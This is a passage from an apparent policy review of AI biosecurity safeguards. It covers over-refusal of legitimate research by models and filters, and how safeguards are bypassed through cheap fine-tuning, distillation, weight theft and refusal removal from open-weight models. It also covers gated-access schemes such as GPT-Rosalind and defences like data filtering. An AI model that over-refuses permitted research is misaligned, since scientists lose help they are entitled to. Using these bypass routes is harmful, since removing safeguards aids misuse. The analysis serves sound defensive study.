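Most models answered more than 98% of BioTIER's benign prompts, and the exceptions were mainly the models with the strictest refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, with most of their mistakes on topics close to the boundary between benign and dangerous. The trade-off between refusing dangerous prompts and answering benign ones varies between models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that another developer's model answered 97.2% of the benign prompts on the same test, while refusing far more of the dangerous ones than most of the models it was compared with.

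Working scientists may fare worse than these figures suggest. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, on 61 analyses adapted from published research. It also tested them on 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data, such as a request to produce a protein that turns out to be a toxin. The 16 combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the real research and between 1% and 62% of the hidden hazards. Nearly all of them refused the real research more often than the hidden hazards.

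Most of these refusals came from the companies' filters before the model examined the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the research tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Combinations that refused more research also refused more hazards (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting to surface wording in both sets. The published research often contained words such as "pathogen". The tasks with hidden hazards did not contain obvious warning words, but they still used technical terms such as "protein expression", which a filter might also recognise.

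The two benchmarks differ partly because BioTIER's benign prompts are mostly short and conceptual, whereas an agent's task has many steps and a refusal at any step ends it. Wintermute and colleagues also chose research with dual-use language and say that refusing some of it may be reasonable. The 74% is therefore not an estimate of how often models refuse biologists in general.

Strict safeguards can even hinder biosecurity work. In *BioFirewall* (2026), three Claude models screened biological sequences, some toxic and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined nearly as many toxins (76.4%) but far fewer harmless sequences (6.6%). Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of comparison because a refusal rate alone ranks models wrongly.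 They keep the prompt's framing constant and vary only how risky the biology is.

### Fine-tuning and copying

Testers with enough skill and time have found at least partial ways past each of the filter systems described above. What the company sells can also weaken a closed API.

One such service is fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can damage a model's refusal training, so a customer can do this by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did it on purpose in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20.

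Fine-tuning through a closed API is less serious than fine-tuning a downloaded model because the tuned copy stays on the company's servers. The company can inspect the customer's examples, test the result before offering it, and keep its separate input and output classifiers running. A probe of the kind Anthropic uses may need recalibrating, because fine-tuning changes the internal numbers it measures. For the most dangerous models, a company can turn fine-tuning off, but customers who need a specialised version then can't make one.

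A customer can also distil a hosted model without access to its weights, by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. In March 2023, a team at Stanford University spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model. The team then spent less than $100 on computing to train a small Meta model on those examples. The resulting chatbot, Alpaca, followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did.

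A copy trained on a closed model's answers learns only what those answers contain. If output screening works, they contain little about weapons. But skill at planning experiments or finding faults in a procedure could carry over, and the copier can add biological knowledge from published papers. The original company's filters don't apply to the copy, and its owner can publish the weights. To counter copying, companies can limit how much each account uses and look for groups of accounts that act together, but an honest firm that processes thousands of documents a day can look much like a copier.

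### Theft of the weights

Input filters, output filters, logging and account controls run on the company's servers, separately from the weights, so a stolen copy of the weights works without them. Refusal training is the only safeguard stored in the weights, and a thief can remove it, as anyone can with a published model. The company also has no more control over a stolen copy than it would have over published weights.

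If a thief steals the weights and keeps them private, fewer people can misuse the model than after an open release. But the thief may be a government or criminal group with the skill to use it, and the company may never learn of the theft. If the thief posts the weights online, the result is an open-weight release that nobody assessed beforehand. The damage could be greater if the stolen copy is a "helpful-only" version, which developers train without refusals so that they can test what a model can do. OpenAI lists theft of such a version among the risks its security is meant to reduce.

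How much protection is enough depends on who might attack. RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the attackers it should usually stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professionals who make an opportunistic attempt.
- Level 3 stops criminal groups and insiders.
- Level 4 stops routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
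- Level 5 stops the operations to which those organisations give top priority.

To move up these levels, a company has to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer employees access to them, and watch for insiders who might steal or leak them. It also has to protect the weights while the model is running, when ordinary encryption of stored files no longer helps. For the top level, RAND recommended physical limits on how fast data can leave the network.

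Such limits are practical because weights are much larger than text. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a connection that carries one megabyte a second could send more than 150 such answers every second. Sending the 810 gigabytes of weights for Llama 3.1 405B over the same connection would take more than nine days. A busy service needs a much faster connection, so its developer would have to combine the limit with monitoring of outgoing data.

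In its 2025 account, OpenAI lists access controls, hardened systems, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and a programme against insider threats, but does not say which attackers these would stop. For GPT-6 Astra, which also reached the company's highest level of cyber capability, OpenAI added encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the weights. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts, noted earlier, is weak evidence that such protection works, because a careful thief would try to leave no trace.

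### Repair, withdrawal and dependence

The main reply to these weaknesses is that a company can correct its mistakes while it holds the only copy. OpenAI watches social media and its own traffic for new jailbreaks and invites selected researchers to submit them for a reward. A response team reproduces each one, then patches the filters or has the model retrained. If no fix is good enough, the company can withdraw the model. Fixing or withdrawing the model does not affect stolen weights, a distilled copy or an answer that someone has saved, and neither can begin until somebody notices the problem.

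Users of a closed API have no say in how the developer changes, filters or retires the model. A laboratory that relies on a hosted model may find a month later that the model refuses a step it used to perform, or that the developer has retired the version the laboratory used for a published result. If the filters wrongly flag a researcher, the researcher has to appeal to the company that runs them. Tse and colleagues want open weights to reduce this dependence.

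Regulators depend on the provider too. Only the provider can see how often its filters block real users, how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans were mistakes. Outsiders can send test prompts to the service, as SecureBio does, but three of the four models SecureBio retested had changed substantially within weeks. A regulator that approved a hosted model after a single test would have to keep testing it or require the provider to report later changes.

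## Gated access: only vetted users

The company behind a public API knows little about its users, so it has to treat a virologist much like anyone else. This is partly why the filters that Wintermute and colleagues tested blocked so much real research. With gated access, the developer checks who users are first, so it can give vetted scientists help that it withholds from the public. How well this works depends on the vetting and on the developer's ability to act if someone it has admitted misuses the model.

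### One check or continuing control

Gated hosting lets a developer keep checking on the people it has approved, whereas with gated download it checks them once, before handing over the weights, and then relies on them to keep their promises.

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, build this difference into their rules. Their report, for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk and asks for less vetting when users stay on a monitored server:

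| Risk level | To download the full model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | No check | No check |
| 2 (low) | Identity and affiliation | No check |
| 3 (medium) | Identity, affiliation and a reason to use the tool | Identity and affiliation |
| 4 (high) | Identity, affiliation and a specific project that needs the tool | Identity, affiliation and a reason to use the tool |

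The lighter checks in the right-hand column make sense only if the host monitors how people use the tool. The left-hand column allows downloads even at level 4, which relies heavily on one check. For the riskier tools, Carter and Butchello suggest that developers could let users work with the weights inside a protected system that prevents export, which is a form of gated hosting with deeper access.

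Some gates check little beyond a user's affiliation. Google DeepMind runs a server where anyone can use AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, but gives the weights only to users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. That requirement separates universities from drug companies but does not show what a person plans to do with the model.

Apertus 1.5, a pair of language models from Swiss public institutions, has an even lighter gate. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the download page records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy and gives the team a way to send updates to people who deploy the models. Anyone who agrees can download the weights. The Apache 2.0 licence also lets recipients pass copies on, so the next user may never see the policy. The team describes the models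 as fully open and does not claim to select users, but a regulator who saw only the word "gated" could easily assume that it does.

### Vetting from application to removal

Identity is the easiest thing to check. For a level 2 download, Carter and Butchello suggest automatically checking an email address or phone number. They want more certainty, from a call or government-issued identification, when a user must also have a reason for access. Confirming identity makes a user easier to trace but does not show that the user is a scientist.

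The reviewer therefore looks at the institution too. An applicant can offer an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of their affiliation. If the reviewer has never heard of the institution, its website may help. For riskier tools, the reviewer also looks for publications, conference talks or a profile on ORCID, a registry that gives researchers permanent identifiers.

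A real scientist may have no need for a dangerous tool, so the stricter checks also cover the user's purpose. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review, reproducing a result and improving a model as good reasons for access wherever possible. This protects normal science, but anyone with the right training can then come up with an acceptable reason.

Evidence about the project is harder to fake. For a level 4 download, the reviewer can ask for grant documents and look for signs that the institution supports or supervises the work. The reviewer can also speak to someone else there who knows the plans, so an impostor would have to deceive or recruit a second person.

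Companies that make DNA to order often check customers more thoroughly when a sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin. They may ask for proof that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. An AI tool supplies only a design, not physical material, which is a reason to ask its users for less. That reason is weaker for tools connected to laboratory robots, which Carter and Butchello say may need extra oversight.

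Next, the user accepts an agreement. Carter and Butchello would let people who download a level 2 model share it only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and would forbid sharing at levels 3 and 4. They suggest asking users to sign the agreement instead of clicking to accept it. An agreement gives a developer who discovers a breach grounds to act, but it cannot stop anyone from copying the file.

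Monitoring depends on hosting the model. Even a count of each user's queries can reveal unusual activity, and the host can ask heavy users for more information. Vetting makes monitoring more useful because the host can compare users' queries with what they said they would do. Carter and Butchello warn that many of these methods are underdeveloped.

Approval also goes out of date when a student graduates, a grant ends or a company changes its plans. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form and contract for organisations that want to use its general models in biology. It requires customers to report material changes and provide further documents on request. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion. After a gated download, a developer can ask a former user to delete the weights but usually cannot confirm the deletion.

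### What six organisations found

Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organisations that had set up managed access or were considering it. One US national laboratory publishes some of its biodefence tools and plans to share its generative design systems with vetted collaborators. It also has systems that feed laboratory results back into AI models, and outsiders can use those systems only on site, under direct supervision.

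Another national laboratory gives outsiders no access to its detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. Federal agencies request scenarios, and the laboratory runs them and presents the results in briefings. The agencies benefit from having experts interpret the output, but few journals will publish findings from a model that other scientists cannot examine.

A small foundation that shares biological datasets for training AI does much less vetting. Partners ask for access by email and receive an account and a key. The foundation has mostly worked with people it already knows, and its main aim in restricting access is to let the contributors of the data publish first.

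The national laboratories already had the computers, lawyers and staff they needed. Smaller organisations found the work expensive. One had built a tool for testing whether DNA companies' order screening can be evaded, and was considering checking each user's identity, affiliation and reason for access. It expected to spend staff time on every applicant and pay legal fees for the agreements. Several interviewees wanted standard licences, which do not yet exist for biological AI tools.

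Shared platforms could spread these costs. For instance, a research funder that hosts tools for its grant holders already knows who they are and what they are working on. But running such a platform would also be expensive, and Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access procedures.

The case studies are better evidence of the burdens of gated access than of how well it works. Several of the organisations were still designing their systems, and none of the case studies reports how often a check admitted the wrong person.

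### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has published unusually detailed rules for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-science research. It introduced the first version in April 2026 for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among them. OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide in June, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). It ended the preview on 11 September and published prices that apply from 5 October, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*.

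According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), approved customers get a model that OpenAI trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its more widely available models. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in biology and calls trusted access the primary safeguard.

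The gain in ability is less consistent. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 found and fixed errors in unpublished laboratory protocols 53.3% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the general model GPT-5.5. It scored 51.2% on virology troubleshooting, for which OpenAI had not specifically trained it, slightly below GPT-5.5's 53.7%. For many customers, the main benefit may be fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers selected institutions a less restricted service, acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers.

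This makes vetting more important. Someone trying to misuse the public service has to get past refusals, filters and later review. Someone who wrongly obtains a GPT-Rosalind account faces fewer refusals and no blocking filter.

#### Who qualifies, and for what

Before approving applicants, OpenAI checks whether they have a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, good research governance and the ability to control who uses it. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening.

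OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes how organisations currently get access. A verified member with authority to represent the organisation applies and explains the intended use. After the reviews, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorises activation. Approval does not automatically cover everyone in the organisation. In large company accounts, the owner is supposed to leave the model switched off by default and switch it on only for approved users. Mistakes are easy at this stage because a user with two roles keeps access if either role allows it.

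OpenAI offers two tiers of access. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for work at the frontier of biology and requires a further review. OpenAI offers the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, only to a limited set of Research customers. It vets Research customers more thoroughly than Discovery customers but monitors them less strictly. The lighter monitoring is convenient for Research customers, but it makes a mistaken approval at that tier more serious.

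Customers may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work by authorised staff. They may not share credentials or build the model into a product for outsiders. API access requires separate approval.

#### Rosalind Biodefense

In May 2026 OpenAI added a programme for people building defences against biological threats. The programme, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, offers sponsored access and launch support for work such as early detection, screening and modelling the spread of disease. Universities, nonprofits, small and midsized companies and other qualified teams can apply from any country. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, the sponsorship is free API use. Applicants have to explain the problem, why AI would help, how they would work responsibly and how they would share their results.

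OpenAI gives selected US government bodies and allied partners with public-health or biodefence missions access to GPT-Rosalind through a separate track. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using AI to design and evaluate medical countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to add GPT-Rosalind to a protein-engineering platform. OpenAI is also extending access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan published in June, excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more harmful, from the approved uses. OpenAI takes its definition of this research from a US executive order.

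Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI briefed the White House and several federal agencies. A little over a week earlier, President Trump had postponed an order that would have created a pre-release government review of the most powerful models. Buntz concludes that OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access. The government has since had some influence over who gets a new model. OpenAI says that, at the government's request, it limited the first preview of its general model GPT-5.6 to partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials.

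OpenAI's system card and access guide describe the checks in detail, but neither reports how many applicants OpenAI has rejected or how many customers have lost access. Outsiders can therefore assess how the checks are designed, but not how often they make mistakes.

### How a gate fails

A vetted organisation can employ someone who wants to cause harm. Such insiders are an especially difficult problem because they have passed the checks honestly and may have laboratory skills that outsiders lack. In the earlier invented example, a gate that stopped 99.5% of misusers lost its advantage over an API once the few who got through were ten times as likely to succeed.

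OpenAI's contract for biology customers using its general models requires them to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees access. The controls might include regular access reviews and background checks. OpenAI can also look for use that does not fit the approved purpose. This works best when the mismatch is large, such as when an account approved for plant genetics is used to ask about human viruses. If an insider works in virology, harmful questions may look like their normal work.

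Unvetted people can also obtain credentials. A scientist might lend a login to a colleague whose application is taking too long, or a criminal might steal one. A host can look for sudden changes in the volume or subject of requests, which are easier to spot when each user has an individual account. If a team shares one API key, the host may know which organisation is sending a request but not which person.

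An applicant can get past the gate earlier by forging an affiliation. An institutional email address shows only that someone controls the account, and anyone can set up a website for a fake research company. Calling a second person at the institution is a stronger check, as long as the reviewer finds the contact details independently. Still, a few of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that basic vetting on a hosted service would make it harder for bots, including large language models, to use a biological tool.

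Someone may break into a vetted user's systems. OpenAI's contract requires customers to report suspected or actual unauthorised access within 24 hours, but that period cannot begin until the customer suspects something. The customer must also cover third parties' losses if someone uses its credentials in violation of the terms. This gives customers a reason to protect their accounts, but it might also make them reluctant to admit a breach.

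A developer that hosts its model can respond to all four failures by closing the account, but one that offers a gated download can only stop giving out new copies.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each laboratory that holds the weights has a 1% chance per year of leaking them, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 18% with 20 laboratories and about 87% with 200. One leak would turn a gated download into an open-weight release, so a gate that works for a small collaboration may fail for a whole scientific field.

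### Who is left outside

Vetting could treat honest scientists unfairly even if it kept out everyone who would misuse the model. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour well-funded, established institutions. New organisations, people outside traditional institutions and researchers in poorer countries find it harder to provide the expected evidence. An independent researcher may have no institutional email address, grant or biosafety office.

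GPT-Rosalind's first customers included large US companies, and organisations elsewhere had to wait about two months for the preview. OpenAI now offers academic laboratories free seats under a separate plan, but only at US universities and without API access. Rosalind Biodefense is open to smaller teams around the world, but only for defensive work. The ordinary routes are for organisations and university laboratories, so independent researchers have few ways to apply.

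Because misusers are rare, nearly everyone that vetting rejects will be honest. Suppose 20,000 scientists and 10 misusers apply for access to a model. If vetting rejects 5% of the scientists and 90% of the misusers, it stops 9 misusers and turns away 1,000 scientists. That could be worth it for a very dangerous model, but so many wrongful rejections make a good appeals process important. OpenAI tells Biodefense applicants that it cannot give detailed feedback on unsuccessful proposals, although they can revise and resubmit them.

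Carter and Butchello reply that hosted access can bring in more people than a public download. Scientists can use a hosted service with a simple interface without the hardware and technical skill needed to run published weights. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees pointed to Galaxy, which gives biologists online access to bioinformatics tools. Developers can also offer part of a product freely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a freely accessible plugin, offered alongside the gated model, that connects other models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

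This reply is convincing for low-risk tools, because Carter and Butchello would let anyone use those through an API. For tools at levels 3 and 4, a scientist still has to pass a check before using the hosted version, so an easy interface doesn't help those who fail. Hosting also does little for laboratories with unreliable internet connections or researchers who need to study the weights themselves. Whether poorer laboratories benefit depends on who pays for the computing.

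Reviewers could accept a wider range of evidence. Carter and Butchello include a "reasonable explanation" as an alternative to the usual credentials, and one interviewee wanted people, not software, to judge applications. This would help honest researchers with unusual careers, but also persuasive impostors. A local scientific body that knows the applicant might reduce that risk, though it would need to be independent enough to reject applicants.

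Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One interviewee said some might fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others, particularly outside the United States, might distrust a platform run by the US government.

The people who build biological models also have reasons to avoid gates. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), in which a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees responds to the framework, points out that these committees reward published code and open weights. Most would not give similar credit for a gated release. The laboratory would also have to keep paying to host a gated model, an expense it can avoid by publishing the weights. Many journals and funders require scientists to make their data and tools openly available.

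## Open-weight release: the weights are published

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including people who would have been refused gated access. The developer can't tell who most of the downloaders are or what they do with the model. This is harmless and often useful for most models, but it is riskier for a model with a dangerous capability because the developer can't undo the release and other people will keep modifying the model.

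### After the download

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had found a similar fault in that model, it could have published a corrected version, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working.

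Users decide whether to install a fix. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications are often built on a few published models, so one flaw can appear in all of those applications and persist wherever nobody installs the new version. Announcing the flaw may help attackers, because they learn what to look for in old copies.

The developer also can no longer see when people misuse the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported their accounts. If they had run a published model on their own computers, there would have been no accounts to ban, and no company would have had a record of their questions.

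Tse and colleagues suggest that developers watch for misuse indirectly by studying how people abuse similar hosted models, examining altered versions on public websites, and sharing incident reports with other companies. Developers can also try to mark the weights so that investigators can trace an altered copy to its source, though a determined user can remove the marks. None of these methods would reveal a small group using a private copy.

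Some developers publish request filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can turn them off. Tse and colleagues still recommend the filters because they prevent accidents, deter unskilled misusers and save honest companies some work.

Freedom from a developer's filters can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly classified its reverse engineering as an attack. It used open-weight models instead. CBS News reported that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Gated access could also have met Hugging Face's need, but only if the company already had an approved account when the attack came.

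### Altered copies

Removing a published model's refusals no longer takes expertise. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes a test in which Financial Times journalists removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about biological weapons that the original had refused to answer.

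Most people don't need to do even that, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The developer of the software the journalists used told them that people had made more than 3,500 models with it, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

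These last figures are the author's own. They show that altered copies are easy to get, but downloads don't show how many people use the models or why. Many users may be tired of having innocent questions refused. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence against the removal of refusals, concludes that this removal has become "a distribution and hosting problem".

Altered image generators have already caused serious harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows how easily ordinary offenders can get altered models. It is weaker evidence about biological weapons, because an image generator produces the abuse material itself, while someone who wants a weapon must still do the laboratory work.

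Size limits who can run the most capable models. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest ones to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. However, a group that altered such a model could rent servers and sell access to it, and its customers would need no more skill than using any chatbot takes.

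The websites that host models are one of the few places where anyone can still intervene, by removing altered copies or checking who downloads them. But Tse and colleagues note that a model's usage restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version, and that nobody has settled who is responsible for harm done with one.

### Why testing the published version is not enough

Developers usually report how a model behaves in the form they publish. *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, states that Reflection's open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are useful to a hospital that plans to run Beam unaltered, but they are little help in estimating what someone who wants to misuse the model could get from an altered copy.

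A derivative, meaning any altered version of a model, may refuse less than the original, or may be more capable because someone has trained it on additional material. People can also connect unaltered weights to search engines, databases or other software that the developer never tested.

What matters for misuse is the most dangerous derivative that an attacker can afford to make. Let *C(d)* be how well derivative *d* performs a harmful task. For an attacker with budget *b*:

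*worst case(b) = the highest C(d) among all derivatives that cost no more than b*

An attacker can always use the published model unmodified, so its test score is only a minimum for the worst case. A developer can get a closer estimate by modifying its own model and testing the result. Tse and colleagues say this gives an upper limit on what an attacker could extract. That is true only if no attacker has more skill, better data or better tools than the developer's testers, and tools usually improve after the release.

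Refusals can also hide what a model can do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. An ordinary test of GLM-5.2 therefore comes closer to showing the most harm it could help cause, because it has few refusals to remove. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards grows as models get larger. A good refusal score could therefore become more misleading over time.

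Few developers test their open-weight models in ways designed for open release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four such approaches and checked whether developers had used them on 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers had used all four on one family and none on most families.

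### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might, and measured what the altered versions could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes this method, which OpenAI's researchers call malicious fine-tuning.

To judge the absolute level of risk, they compared the altered models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability. To judge how much risk the release would add, they compared the altered models with three leading open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

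The maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored below o3 overall on OpenAI's internal tests. On biology benchmarks, they scored about the same as the best existing open-weight models or slightly higher. The researchers also found that, on most of these benchmarks, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. On the test of laboratory know-how where gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of o3, Zhang reports that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably.

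The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. They say these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This was a much more demanding test than asking the published model dangerous questions. An AI company's own researchers can probably get more out of a model than most misusers could. The main weakness is that the result dates from August 2025. People can now fine-tune the same weights with newer data and connect them to newer tools, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than the test found.

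Comparison with other open models also allows the gradual drift in the baseline described earlier, as Meta's assessment of its own Code World Model shows. Meta compared the model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe because it consistently performed at or below the level of those models on chemical and biological tests. OpenAI had accepted a possible small increase in capability when it released gpt-oss, which then became part of the standard by which Meta judged its own release.

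### RAND's study of open-weight models and biosecurity

In a 2026 study, RAND researchers tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said in a RAND interview that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable actors could obtain such a model and remove its safeguards.

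Guerra does not name the models or give a price in the interview, so her account doesn't show how much removal costs. But it is consistent with the journalists' experience with Llama 3.3. It also suggests that OpenAI's 2025 comparisons may not remain reassuring, since the company's argument depended on gpt-oss being less capable than the best closed models.

She is much more cautious about what this means for an actual attack. She says that getting information from a model is one small step, and that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it.

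Safeguards may also be weaker than they appear, even when intact. *Decoy Direction Optimization* cites a controlled study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on dual-use biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. If that is typical, removing refusals helps misusers less than one might expect, because many could have got much of the information anyway.

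Guerra wants to put obstacles at every step towards an attack. RAND's strategy combines limits on access to information with screening of DNA and RNA orders, early detection of misuse, and rapid response to an attack, including identifying who carried it out. Of these measures, only the limits on information depend on how developers release their models. She thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a state with a sophisticated weapons programme.

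### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can instead remove text on dangerous subjects from the training data before training, so that the model never learns that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch.

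They filtered the training documents in two steps. First, a program searched for keywords, such as "pathogen", that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few keywords to need further review and were kept. A classifier then sorted the rest into potentially dangerous material and ordinary biology. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and all the filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

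The team also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second step and removed every document the keyword search had flagged. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Many of these must have been harmless, but the team accepted that to miss as little dangerous material as possible.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. To test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, the team fine-tuned the models on text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. The safeguards that the team added to finished models withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

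This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. An attacker with good data could keep training for much longer at a small fraction of the cost of building a model. The models were also small by current standards. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half the questions correctly on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would score 25%. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need more extensive filtering.

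#### When the information comes from outside

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would, the model could read, summarise and reason about it, even though it had never learned the facts.

Filtering therefore hinders novices most, because they may not know what to look for or which sources to trust. An expert who already has the relevant papers can give them to the model. A good search tool narrows this difference by finding the papers for the novice.

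The team combined filtering with circuit breaking, which is additional training that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material. This gave some protection when the dangerous information came from outside the model. But none of the defences they tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

#### Results elsewhere

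Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, found filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. The difference is hard to explain because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used for filtering.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering is also difficult for cyber, because the knowledge needed to attack a computer system is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it. Biological AI models, which learn from sequences instead of text, raise separate problems.

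Removing a whole field also makes the model less useful to people who work in it. Tse and colleagues describe early research that might reduce this problem by confining selected abilities to separate parts of a model during training. A developer could then publish the model without those parts and perhaps offer the complete version to vetted scientists. Researchers have so far demonstrated this method only at small scale.

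### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard when one has the weights. Researchers generally measure it, according to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, by counting how many steps of hostile fine-tuning a safeguard withstands before the dangerous capability returns. The reported figures vary enormously:

| Safeguard | Reported durability | Main weakness |
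|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A few steps | The model keeps the dangerous knowledge |
| Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model | In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten examples defeats it | It often hides knowledge instead of erasing it |
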